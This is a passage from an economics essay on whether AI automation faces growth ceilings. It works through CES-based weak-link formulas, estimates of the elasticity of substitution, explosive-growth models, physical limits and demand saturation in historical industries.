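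(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so when the cost share s is small, the percentage gain in output is about equal to s. This is how Jones gets a gain of about 2 percent from infinite software. The gain would be 0.9 percent at σ = 0.3 and 6 percent at σ = 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti also consider automating all cognitive work. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they suppose that half of this pays for work a person could do remotely on a computer, so s is one third. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in this third of the economy raises output by about 19 percent (they give 18). Output rises by 50 percent with σ at 0.5 and more than triples with σ at 0.75.

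When σ is low, a finite increase in cognitive work can produce almost the same gain as an infinite one. With σ at 0.3, a tenfold increase produces nearly all of the 19 percent gain. But the formula depends heavily on Jones and Tonetti's assumption of "no other changes".

### What happens when the freed workers move

In that calculation, the quantity of everything outside cognitive work stays fixed, so people displaced from cognitive work produce nothing elsewhere. This might describe the first months after a sudden breakthrough, but it is an odd assumption for a forecast covering decades.

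The following three steps extend Jones and Tonetti's result to the case in which the freed inputs move, a version of the exercise they do not publish.

1. A share s of spending goes to the tasks that machines will take over. If an hour of work or a machine earns the same everywhere, those tasks also use a share s of the economy's inputs, and the other tasks use 1 − s.
2. Infinite productivity frees all the inputs in the automated tasks. When they move, the inputs in the other tasks rise from 1 − s to 1, a factor of 1/(1 − s).
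3. The other tasks then produce 1/(1 − s) times as much. Since they alone determine output, the original gain is multiplied by the same factor.

Multiplying the two adds 1 to the exponent, and σ/(1 − σ) + 1 = 1/(1 − σ). With the freed inputs at work elsewhere, output is therefore multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

As the log gain rises, the exact formula for finite gains in the previous section approaches the same limit. The same exponent appears elsewhere in Jones and Tonetti's paper, in their description of how labour productivity rises as workers concentrate on fewer tasks.

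| σ | Software (s = 2%), nothing moves | Software, inputs move | Cognitive work (s = 1/3), nothing moves | Cognitive work, inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 3.38 | 5.06 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

For cognitive work at σ = 0.3, the gain rises from 19 percent to 78 percent. Most of the 78 percent comes from having 50 percent more inputs in the rest of the economy.

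The row for σ = 0 is Amdahl's law. Here people use tasks in fixed proportions, so even an unlimited supply of cognitive work adds nothing to output unless the other tasks expand too. The gain is therefore zero if inputs stay in their original tasks. If they move, the exponent is 1 and the gain is 1/(1 − s), as for the lawyer. When the productivity gain k in cognitive tasks is finite, setting σ to 0 in the exact formula gives 1/((1 − s) + s/k). Amdahl's law assumes that inputs move, since a lawyer who saves eight hours can spend them on the next set of contracts.

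When σ is one or more, there is no ceiling in either case, because buyers can substitute cheap tasks for slow ones well enough to make up for any shortage. At σ = 2, for instance, if cognitive work accounts for a third of costs, a thousandfold rise in its productivity multiplies output by more than 300.

How close a real economy gets to the larger figure depends on how easily workers and capital can move between tasks. Cognitive workers may be able to retrain, but machines and buildings that suit one job may be useless for another. If σ = 0.3 and all the cognitive workers switch to the remaining human tasks, doubling the workforce there, while the stock of machines stays the same, output rises by 48 percent, about midway between 19 and 78. Firms would presumably build more machines over time, which would raise the gain further.

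Retraining is slow too. In US data for 2010–19, Korinek and colleagues find that only 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job took one outside cognitive occupations. They expect switching to be harder for workers whom AI displaces. The smaller exponent may therefore be the better approximation for a forecast of the next few years, while the larger one is the natural starting point for a forecast to 2060. Using the smaller exponent over several decades would set the ceiling much too low.

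### Physical work as the limit on intelligence

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) builds a model around one thing that stays scarce. Kording works on AI and Marinescu is an economist, and they wanted to turn the disagreement between their fields into one about measurable quantities.

The model divides the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do without being physically present, and a physical sector. A surgeon, a teacher in a classroom and a barrister in court all belong to the physical sector, however much thinking their work involves. Each sector has its own kind of capital, and workers move freely between the two. A CES function combines the output of both sectors. AI can replace people fairly easily in intelligence tasks, while machines replace them much less easily in physical ones.

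If the two sectors are complements (σ below one), each further increase in intelligence adds less to output, and the total gain levels off as long as physical inputs stay fixed. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. In their example of a school, AI might greatly improve the teaching materials, but somebody still has to deliver them in a room where children can learn.

Their simulations focus on wages. With a fixed stock of AI capital, wages first rise as automation spreads through the intelligence sector, then fall as more workers crowd into physical jobs. If AI capital instead doubles every six months, wages rise throughout automation and level off some time after AI takes over all intelligence work. If the sectors are substitutes, wages can keep rising without limit after that point, because output no longer depends on physical production.

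This resembles the 48 percent case above, in which workers move but the stock of machines doesn't grow. So the ceiling stays fixed only if the physical side of the economy does. Kording and Marinescu treat the sectors differently because robots have improved much more slowly than software, a trend that may not continue. They also allow that technology may gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would make the two sectors easier to substitute for each other.

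Their direct evidence for saturation is weaker than the logic of the model. They cite research showing that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and that each researcher has contributed less as the number of researchers has grown. Both findings show diminishing returns, which, as the first section explained, can continue without ever reaching a plateau. Differences in intelligence between people are also small compared with the changes a long-run forecast of AI has to cover.

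### Evidence on the elasticity of substitution

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. If cognitive work accounts for a third of costs and inputs can move freely, the ceiling is 1.78 times current output at σ = 0.3 and 3.9 times at σ = 0.7. Published estimates of σ cover that range and more, partly because they measure substitution between different things.

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution concern capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite Gechert and colleagues, who reviewed many studies and argue for a mean of 0.3. Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. Kording and Marinescu apply Oberfield and Raval's estimate, which is for manufacturing, to substitution between their physical and intelligence sectors. This is a considerable extrapolation, because the elasticity between machines and workers in a factory needn't equal the elasticity between office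 work and physical work in general.

Jones and Tonetti use the estimates of capital–labour substitution as an upper limit on the σ in the ceiling formula. When wages rise, firms can shift towards tasks that use less labour, and they can also automate more tasks. The estimates may include both responses, while σ covers only the shift between tasks. σ should therefore be lower than the estimates, which is why they choose 0.3.

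Studies of occupations give a less consistent answer. Korinek and colleagues base their σ of 0.5 on an estimate by Humlum across three broad groups of occupations, but they also cite work by Burstein, Morales and Vogel as evidence that σ may exceed one. In software production, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI and human effort. They attribute the small rise in releases to human bottlenecks.

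Jones and Tonetti's account of past growth offers another check. They estimate how fast machines and people have each improved at their tasks since 1950. Their method implies that productivity growth from all sources other than machines, including people getting better at given tasks, was at most −0.9 percent a year if σ is 0.5, −0.1 percent if it is 0.3, and 0.4 percent if it is 0.1. Seventy years of decline at 0.9 percent a year is hard to believe, so the results favour a low σ. But they rely on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks firms had automated in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the limit at 0.3 rises to 1.1 percent, and a σ of 0.3 no longer implies a decline.

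A value below one is therefore fairly well supported for broad categories such as capital and labour. But the formula uses the value for tasks, where the evidence is thinner. Narrower categories can behave differently. For example, two ways of drafting the same letter are close substitutes, unlike drafting a contract and wiring a house.

### Computing's falling share of GDP

Computing comes closest to a natural experiment because its price has fallen so far for so long. Jones and Tonetti use BLS data on the share of US private business income earned by the owners of computers and other information technology. That share rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. They interpret the fall as a sign that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below one, because in that case an input's share of income falls as it gets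 cheaper.

The direction of the fall supports them, but its size needs more explanation. If computing became ten times cheaper relative to everything else after 2000, its share should have dropped from 4.3 percent to about 0.9 percent, assuming a σ of 0.3 and no new uses. With the same price fall, a drop to only 3.0 percent implies a σ of about 0.84, and a larger price fall would imply a value even closer to one.

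The difference probably arose because people kept finding new work for computers. Each newly automated task raises computing's share, while cheaper machines lower it, so the two effects partly cancel out. This would also explain why the share rose in the late 1990s, when prices were falling quickly. The series alone therefore can't distinguish a σ of 0.3 with many new uses from a σ of 0.8 with few. The distinction matters for a forecast because a low σ sets a low ceiling for a fixed list of tasks, but the list may keep growing. The data predate most of the recent spending on AI data centres, which may have pushed the share up again.

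### Whether σ stays constant over very large changes

All these estimates come from changes in price or quantity that are small compared with those in long-run forecasts. Extending them with a CES function means assuming that σ is the same after a thousandfold fall in cost as after a 10 percent fall. No study has tested this assumption for anything as large as a third of the economy.

Critics of low ceilings have a good reason to expect σ to rise. When one input becomes almost free, firms have a strong incentive to redesign production to use less of the scarce ones. A clinic that can't hire more doctors for physical examinations might replace some of those examinations with continuous monitoring and remote diagnosis. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes how tightly weak links will constrain growth, and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year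 by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. Part of that gap comes from expecting automation to happen earlier, which is separate from σ.

A worked example shows how much a change in σ would matter. If cognitive work starts at a third of costs, inputs can move, and σ is 0.3, a tenfold fall in the cost of cognitive work raises output by 56 percent and reduces cognitive work's share of costs to 9 percent. If the cost then falls another hundredfold and σ stays at 0.3, the total gain reaches only 77 percent, just below the ceiling of 78 percent. If firms have instead redesigned their work so that σ is 1 after the first tenfold fall, the total gain reaches 137 percent and there is no ceiling. Data from the first tenfold fall could not distinguish the two cases.

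The elasticity could also fall. *AI and Scale* (2026) models the spread of computer vision, in which firms pay a fixed cost to train a system and a smaller cost each time they use it. The model projects that 23 percent of firms, accounting for 60 percent of employment, will have automated by 2035. Over that period, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI declines from above one to below one. This elasticity includes firms' decisions about which tasks to automate, so it isn't the σ in the ceiling formula, but its decline shows that an estimate made early in a technology's spread can be too high later.

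## What happens to the ceiling when automation keeps spreading

The ceilings calculated so far are based on a fixed list of tasks that machines can do. When machines take over more tasks, the ceiling rises, and over several decades this rise can matter more than the ceiling's current level.

In the United States in 1950, for example, about 35 percent of private business income went to the owners of capital, according to the figures that Jones and Tonetti use. With σ at 0.3, infinitely productive machines, used only in the tasks that machines already did, would have raised output to a ceiling of (1/0.65)^(0.3/0.7) times its 1950 level, an increase of 20 percent. But by 2023 output per unit of labour had risen about fivefold. The capital share was then 42 percent, which puts the new ceiling 26 percent above 2023 output.

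### How fast the ceiling moves

Suppose people do a fraction m of all tasks, and machines do the rest so well that only the human tasks limit output. If workers can move freely among the human tasks, then

ceiling on output is proportional to (1/m)^(1/(1−σ))

This is the earlier formula for inputs that can move, with m in place of 1 − s. At σ = 0.3, halving m raises the ceiling 2.7-fold.

Jones and Tonetti estimate the share of tasks that machines did in four different years. The last column below shows the formula's result for each estimate.

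| Year | Tasks done by machines | Ceiling relative to 1950 (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 1975 | 55% | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 72% | 3.5 |
| 2023 | 81% | 6.1 |

Automating a task raises the ceiling more when people have fewer tasks left. Automating one percentage point of tasks raises it by about 1.5 percent when people do all the tasks, and by 16 percent when they do only a tenth of them. This is why Jones expects large gains to come late, after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

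### Freezing automation in 1950

To measure how much past growth depended on the spread of automation, Jones and Tonetti ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. They split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at given tasks and every other source of productivity. In private business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. With the list of tasks frozen and σ below one, capital's share of income would have fallen as machines became cheaper to use. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this share would have been close to zero by 2023, so even very fast progress in machines would have added almost nothing. TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage point a year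 lower than the actual 1.2 percent, a reduction of 87 percent.

The loss of TFP growth is 57 percent at σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.5 it is 134 percent, which means that TFP would have fallen. The loss also varies by industry. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed 57 percent of later TFP growth in motor vehicles and 20 percent in computers.

The test assumes that machines would have improved at the same rate however few tasks they did. This assumption simplifies the accounting but is unlikely to hold, because firms have less reason to improve machines whose uses are shrinking.

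A bigger weakness is the measure of automation, which relies on answers from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list tasks that each sector had needed throughout the period and that a person could in principle do. They then asked how far firms had automated each task in different decades. The answers imply that machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks in private business each year.

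If the true rate was half as high, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti don't publish a figure for lost growth in that case, but with capital's share at about 35 percent, their formula shows only that the loss is at least about 3 percent.

In the January 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the queries many times to estimate the error. In that version, freezing automation eliminates essentially all TFP growth. The general finding that growth depended on machines taking over more tasks seems more reliable than the 87 percent figure.

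Jones and Tonetti also assume a fixed list of tasks, treating a GPS-guided tractor as a new way to do an old task, tilling the soil. If the economy keeps creating new tasks that only people can do, m shrinks more slowly than in their figures, so the ceiling rises more slowly too.

### Three long-run cases

What happens in the long run depends on the path of m, the share of tasks left to people.

Suppose the last 5 percent of tasks are never automated. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if workers stay in their old tasks, infinite productivity in the other 95 percent multiplies output by 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 3.6 at σ = 0.3. If all workers move into the last 5 percent instead, the estimates for 2023 imply a ceiling of about 8.5 times that year's output per worker. With only 1 percent of tasks left, that ceiling would be about 85 times.

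Even this ceiling can rise, because people can get better at the remaining work. Output per person eventually grows as fast as they improve. Jones and Tonetti assume an improvement of 0.5 percent a year, which would raise the ceiling by about 65 percent over a century.

If all tasks are automated by a finite date, output from then on depends only on the number of machines and their productivity. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes full automation of production as the point at which machines can self-replicate.

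Jones and Tonetti's starting values show why growth can then speed up. They assume that the economy invests 20 percent of output, that 5 percent of machines wear out each year, and that $2.50 of capital produces $1 of output a year. If machines could do everything at that productivity, their number would grow by 3 percent a year (0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05). Doubling their productivity would raise this to 11 percent, and doubling it again would raise it to 27 percent. If better machines also speed up research into still better machines, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. In some models, output then becomes infinite at a finite date.

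If the human share of tasks tends to zero but never reaches it, there is always a weak link, but there needn't be a fixed ceiling. If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, the ceiling grows at a rate of x/(1−σ). With x at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, that is about 2.4 percent a year indefinitely. If x keeps rising, growth accelerates and may become explosive. So a forecaster can infer little about long-run growth from the existence of tasks that machines can't yet do, unless they also know how quickly the set of such tasks is shrinking.

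### Simulations to 2060 and beyond

Jones and Tonetti put all three cases into a model in which research also benefits from automation. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. But ideas also get harder to find. If research spending stays constant, doubling the stock of ideas cuts the flow of new ones to a quarter of what it was.

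They run the model at two speeds. The first continues the pattern of private business since 1950, while in the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. The newest figures come from slides for a lecture Jones gave in May 2026. The table matches these figures to the years in the March paper, on the assumption that both mark the same points.

| Simulation | March 2026 | May 2026 |
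|---|---|---|
| Past pattern: income in 2060 compared with a constant-growth trend | 13% higher | 15% higher |
| Past pattern: growth in 2075 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Computer speed: growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Computer speed: growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |

In the January version, the gain by 2060 was 19 percent. The slow simulation has therefore been fairly stable between versions, unlike the fast one, which has changed a lot. The assumed σ may also have changed, since Bayesian Investor says the model uses 0.2, while the March paper uses 0.3.

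If automation continues its past pattern, the three long-run cases are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so a forecast to 2060 doesn't depend on whether some tasks will always need people. It does depend on this if machines improve at computer speed, because in the March version income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The fast simulation also starts with growth above 4 percent a year, about twice the historical average, so its dates may be too early even if machines start to improve that quickly.

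Whether growth eventually explodes in the intermediate case depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly extra output feeds back into more output. They approximate it from data as

Φ ≈ (human improvement + x/(1−σ)) / growth rate of output

Growth explodes if Φ is above one, but if Φ is below one it settles at a constant rate of Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. For the past pattern, the full model gives Φ = 0.95 and long-run growth of 19 percent a year, though the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. At computer speed, Φ is about 2, so growth explodes.

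A Φ of 0.95 is too close to one to show whether this economy has explosive growth in its distant future. In the approximation, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases Φ to about 1.3, and halving the automation rate lowers it to about 0.6. The long-run outcome therefore depends on the two inputs with the weakest evidence, although neither has much effect on the next few decades.

### Models in which growth explodes

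*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) describes two possibilities. Tasks that resist automation can hold growth back for a long time, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. As Jones and Tonetti describe it, the model assumes that machines and people never get better at a given task, and it takes the pace of automation as given. Disagreement since 2019 has mostly been about how soon full automation could happen and how much the remaining human work would slow it.

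Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, accept that something might prevent explosive growth but find many of the usual objections too vague. Critics often say that physical limits, or inputs that people cannot produce more of, will quickly become bottlenecks, but Erdil and Besiroglu reply that they rarely calculate how much acceleration such limits would still allow. An economy could grow at 30 percent a year for two decades before meeting a limit, and a forecast for those decades would need to include the acceleration.

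The most detailed recent case comes from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which distinguishes two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research helps others. For example, better software might help engineers design better chips. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

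In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in other sectors produce infinite output within six years. The simulation assumes that degree of automation, so the six years are not a forecast of when it will arrive.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if tasks are automated fast enough. The ceiling formula gives a rough estimate of the speed required for the whole economy. If people don't improve at their remaining tasks, sustained growth at rate g requires machines to take over a fraction 1 − (1+g)^(−(1−σ)) of those tasks every year.

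| Sustained growth in output per worker | Remaining tasks automated each year, σ = 0.3 | Same, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 13% | 8% | 6% |
| 30% | 17% | 12% |

Growth of 30 percent a year requires automation to proceed about ten times as fast as Jones and Tonetti estimate it did in the past. Output can become infinite at a finite date only if the share of tasks left to people reaches zero by then.

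### AI that improves AI

AI research might meet this condition long before the rest of the economy does. Benjamin Jones (2025) models how AI could speed up a field of research and finds that the effect depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work in some field at unlimited speed, and all the human researchers move to the remaining 10 percent. The ceiling formula then gives a research speed-up of 10-fold if σ is 0, 27-fold if σ is 0.3 and about 370-fold if σ is 0.61. The last value of σ is the baseline in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), taken from an economic model by the research group Epoch AI. The paper's range for σ runs from 0 to 0.83, and at 0.83 the formula gives a speed-up of more than 700,000-fold, so the range puts almost no limit on the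 possible speed-up.

The same work estimates the distribution of task lengths from 96 tasks on which METR measures AI systems. If the distribution follows a power law with the estimated index of 1.31, doubling the length of task that AI can handle cuts the share of tasks it cannot handle by 60 percent. By METR's measure, the length AI can handle has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace AI would take over about 92 percent of the remaining tasks each year, compared with 1.7 percent in Jones and Tonetti's history.

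Much of the disagreement about growth is over whether to extrapolate the historical rate of 1.7 percent or the 92 percent rate from METR's tasks. The 92 percent rate is far too high for the whole economy, because METR's tasks are mostly software work and its measure requires only a 50 percent success rate. For AI research itself, 1.7 percent is probably far too low.

Explosive models also tend to assume that research can absorb any number of researchers. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, doubling research spending always doubles the flow of ideas. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a constant response is implausible when AI enormously increases the number of researchers, because some steps must wait for the results of others. If the response fell by half as research expanded, Φ in the computer-speed simulation would drop from 2.06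 to 1.03, barely enough for explosive growth. Epoch AI still considers a technological explosion probable, but finds the usual empirical case for it weaker.

### Which human work limits growth

All the calculations with σ below one treat every task as essential. Restrepo questions this in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), which distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it could grow without. Growing food and generating electricity are plausibly bottlenecks, while live theatre is plausibly supplementary. Restrepo argues that once computers can do all valuable work, a growing supply of computing power will lead the economy to automate all the bottlenecks. People may keep some supplementary work, but output will grow with computing power either way.

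On this view, a list of jobs that machines can't do is weak evidence for a ceiling. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Rewiring looks like a bottleneck, since factories and data centres need electricians, but running a kindergarten class looks more supplementary, at least if the question is how many machines the economy can build.

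However, GDP also includes services such as kindergartens, so Baumol's cost disease could slow measured growth even while factories expand very quickly. Forecasters should therefore say whether a ceiling applies to GDP or to the production of machines.

The physical bottlenecks are the more serious objection to Restrepo's conclusion. Computing power can't lay cables or pour concrete without robots, and this constraint is behind Kording and Marinescu's intelligence saturation. Bayesian Investor agrees that this is the central question and expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around 2030. Bayesian Investor argues that robot software can already learn much as people do and mainly needs more data and computing power, so the main constraint left is ordinary hardware engineering.

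That date is optimistic, in part because after designing a capable robot, firms still have to build enough of them to replace a large part of the physical workforce. But a forecast to 2060 covers another three decades. If robots become good and cheap at any point in that time, a ceiling based on physical labour disappears. Bayesian Investor points out that σ between human and machine tasks then no longer matters, because the remaining weak links aren't human.

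### Whether innovation will target the weak links

Critics of slow-growth models also argue that firms will try to automate the weak links. As other work gets cheaper, the tasks that stay expensive take a growing share of spending, so automating them becomes more profitable. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) raises this as its first objection to Jones and Tonetti's model. In that model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, so inventors can't concentrate on whatever is holding output back.

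Coey also notes that the model doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI improving AI. The model also has each task done by either a machine or a person, never both together. If a care worker with an AI assistant can look after more patients, the weak link itself becomes more productive. If AI raised the rate at which people improve at their remaining tasks from 0.5 to 2 percent a year, the ceiling with permanent weak links would rise about sevenfold in a century, instead of 1.65-fold.

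One reply is that firms had good reason to automate people's work throughout the period Jones and Tonetti study, because labour always took more than half of business income. The estimated automation rate of roughly 2 percent a year already includes their efforts, and it slowed slightly after 2000. The tasks that remain may be the hard ones. Jones gives self-driving cars as an example of how long one such task can take to automate. They are still spreading more than 20 years after the DARPA challenge of 2005, a robot car race sponsored by the US defence department, even though the potential reward was obvious all along.

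The historical record would be a poor guide, though, if the tools of invention have changed. Earlier inventors usually needed a separate machine for each task, whereas one AI model can learn many. Jones and Tonetti's data for individual industries end in 2017, or 2021 for agriculture, so they contain almost nothing about such models. Their estimates for software, where the automation rate has risen substantially, fit the critics' case better than their estimates for the whole economy. Coey admits that "it takes a model to beat a model" and doesn't offer one. Directed innovation is a good reason to test higher automation rates, but nobody has yet established how much higher they should be.

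### Where an infinite forecast has to stop

A model that predicts infinite output at a finite date must become inaccurate before that date, because machines need energy, materials and time to build. Adding these limits to the model would show how much of the forecast still holds.

A simple equation shows what happens. Let output Y start at 1 and grow at 5 percent a year, and let the growth rate rise with the square root of output. Then

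Y = 1/(1 − 0.025t)²

The denominator reaches zero after 40 years. Before that, output passes these levels:

| Output compared with the start | Years needed | Annual growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 27.4 | 16% |
| 100 times | 36.0 | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 38.7 | 158% |
| 10,000 times | 39.6 | 500% |
| infinite | 40.0 | infinite |

(The growth rates are continuous, so 158 percent means that output doubles about every five months.)

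If output stops growing at 1,000 times its starting level, the first 38 years of the forecast stay the same, and only the last 15 months before output would have become infinite are different. A distant physical limit is therefore a weak argument against rapid growth in the meantime, which supports Erdil and Besiroglu's complaint.

Energy may well be such a distant limit. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries very roughly 9,000 times as much energy as people now use, and output per unit of energy can also rise. Collecting even a small part of that sunlight would require an enormous amount of construction, so the speed of building is likely to limit growth before the total energy supply does. If factories, power stations and chip plants can't double in number more than once a year, growth in the example reaches that speed after about 37 years, when output is 190 times its starting level.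 Output then doubles every year but never becomes infinite. In year 40, when the original equation gives infinite output, it is about 1,400 times the starting level.

This kind of limit matters most for forecasts with very early dates. An explosion within six years, as in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, leaves little time to build power stations and chip plants. Some of the growth could come from better software on existing computers, but the rest would have to wait until those facilities were built.

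Scarce natural resources could also limit output much earlier. Conversable Economist points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources. If such resources account for 5 percent of costs, and everything else becomes unlimited while their supply and productivity stay fixed, the rise in output depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between resources and other inputs. Output rises 3.6-fold if σ is 0.3, 20-fold if it is 0.5, and about 1,100-fold if it is 0.7. The limit could therefore be close or very far away, and we can't infer which from estimates of σ for capital and labour. It would also rise if technology made each hectare of land or tonne of copper more productive.

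Once growth meets a limit, it falls to the rate at which people can raise that limit, for example by building more power stations or using less energy per unit of output. If σ is below one, the owners of the scarce input also receive a growing share of income. In an economy run by machines, that might mean the owners of land, energy or chip plants. (Demand for the output could level off first, which is a separate limit.)

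The cap on output also matters when forecasters average several scenarios. If one scenario with a 1 percent probability reaches infinite output, the average is infinite whatever the other scenarios contain. Capping that scenario at 1,000 times current output makes it add 10 times current output to the average, and capping it at 10,000 times makes it add 100 times. The average then depends mostly on the cap, while the median hardly changes.

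## How demand for one automated product levels off

A single industry can reach a ceiling long before the whole economy does. The timing depends on how much more people buy as automation makes the industry's product cheaper.

### From a lower price to employment

Suppose a weaver earns $20 an hour and makes 10 yards of cloth in that time. If wages are the only cost and mills compete, cloth sells for $2 a yard. A better loom then raises output to 20 yards an hour, and competition brings the price down to $1. If people now buy three times as much cloth, the mills' hours of work and revenue both rise by 50 percent. If people buy only one and a half times as much, both fall by a quarter.

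For small changes, the rule is

growth in employment ≈ (price elasticity of demand − 1) × growth in labour productivity

The turning point is therefore a demand elasticity of one, as in the earlier example of light. Faster automation doesn't change whether employment rises or falls. Bessen (2018) points out in *AI and Jobs* that it creates jobs faster if demand is elastic enough.

Population growth delays the point at which employment starts to fall. If productivity rises by 3 percent a year and the population by 1.5 percent, employment keeps growing until the price elasticity of demand falls to 0.5. Costs other than labour make employment start to fall sooner. If labour makes up half the cost of a product and the other costs stay the same, a 10 percent fall in labour per unit lowers the price by only 5 percent. Revenue still rises if the elasticity is above one, but employment rises only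 if it is above about two.

A demand elasticity slightly above one may therefore not protect jobs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for positions. With an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, and reduced hiring accounts for more of this rise than dismissals do. With an elasticity of 4, unemployment rises by 0.7 points, and with 8, by 0.3. AI does about a third of the work either way, but when demand is very elastic, AI mostly fills new positions.

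If a machine does a whole job, the elasticity of demand no longer affects employment in that job. Such complete automation has been rare so far. Bessen found that automation had largely eliminated only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census by 2010, elevator operator. He limits his analysis of AI to the next 10 or 20 years partly because AI may later replace many more occupations completely.

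### Demand curves with and without a ceiling

The simplest demand curve has a constant price elasticity. If the elasticity is 2, every halving of the price quadruples the quantity people buy, however much they already own, so the quantity grows without limit as the price falls. The curve is popular because it needs only the elasticity and a starting point.

A curve with a ceiling comes from an idea that Jules Dupuit published in 1844. When stone gets cheaper, people start using it for less valuable purposes, such as paving roads. Suppose every possible use of a product has a value, and people buy enough for all the uses that are worth more than the price. As the price falls, they add less and less valuable uses until none are left. One convenient formula for this is

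quantity = Q/(1 + (p/p0)^b)

Here Q is the ceiling, p is the price, p0 is the price at which people buy half of Q, and b determines how steeply demand rises. The elasticity is

elasticity = b × (1 − quantity/Q)

The price elasticity of demand starts near b, when people buy very little, and falls towards zero as purchases approach the ceiling Q. With b = 3, the elasticity equals one when the quantity is two thirds of Q. At that point (p/p0)³ is one half, so the price is about 79 percent of p0.

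The table sets Q at 100 and p0 at 1. Revenue also tracks employment if wages are constant and the only cost. The last column is a forecast by someone who has seen the price fall from 2 to 1 and assumes a constant elasticity.

| Price | Quantity | Elasticity | Revenue | Revenue forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 2.7 | 22 | 22 |
| 1 | 50 | 1.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.79 | 67 | 1.0 | 53 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 89 | 0.33 | 44 | 113 |
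| 0.25 | 98 | 0.05 | 25 | 253 |
| 0.1 | 99.9 | 0.003 | 10 | 739 |

Between prices of 2 and 1, the quantity rises 4.5-fold, which implies an elasticity of about 2.2. The fitted curve is never more than 10 percent off in that range, so the forecaster has little reason to doubt it. When the price halves again, the forecaster expects employment to more than double, but it falls by 11 percent. At a tenth of p0, the forecast is 74 times too high. Splitting the data would have given some warning, since the elasticity is about 2.5 over the first half of the price fall (in logs) and 1.9 over the second.

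The point at which employment peaks depends on the shape of the demand curve. If demand is a straight line, employment peaks when the quantity demanded reaches half its ceiling. If demand is exponential, so that equal cuts in price raise the quantity by equal percentages, employment peaks at 37 percent of the ceiling.

### Cloth, steel and cars

The first section described how employment in three American industries rose and then fell as they automated. In *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, Bessen tests whether a demand curve with a ceiling can explain this. He measures demand per person as domestic output (yards of cloth, tons of raw steel or number of vehicles) plus net imports, divided by population. He uses labour productivity in place of the price relative to wages, because the two should move together in a competitive industry. Their correlation was 0.98 for cloth and 0.88 for steel.

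He assumes that the values people place on different uses follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. He then estimates the curve's centre and spread, as well as the ceiling on demand.

| | Cotton cloth | Steel | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years fitted | 1820–1995 | 1860–1982 | 1910–2007 |
| Annual growth in labour productivity | 2.9% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Early elasticity | 2.13 (1810) | 3.49 (1860) | 6.77 (1910) |
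| Late elasticity | 0.02 (1995) | 0.16 (1982) | 0.15 (2007) |
| Ceiling per person per year | 133 yards | 0.68 short tons | 0.065 vehicles |
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.984 |
| Consumption when elasticity reaches one, as share of ceiling | 24% | 52% | 70% |

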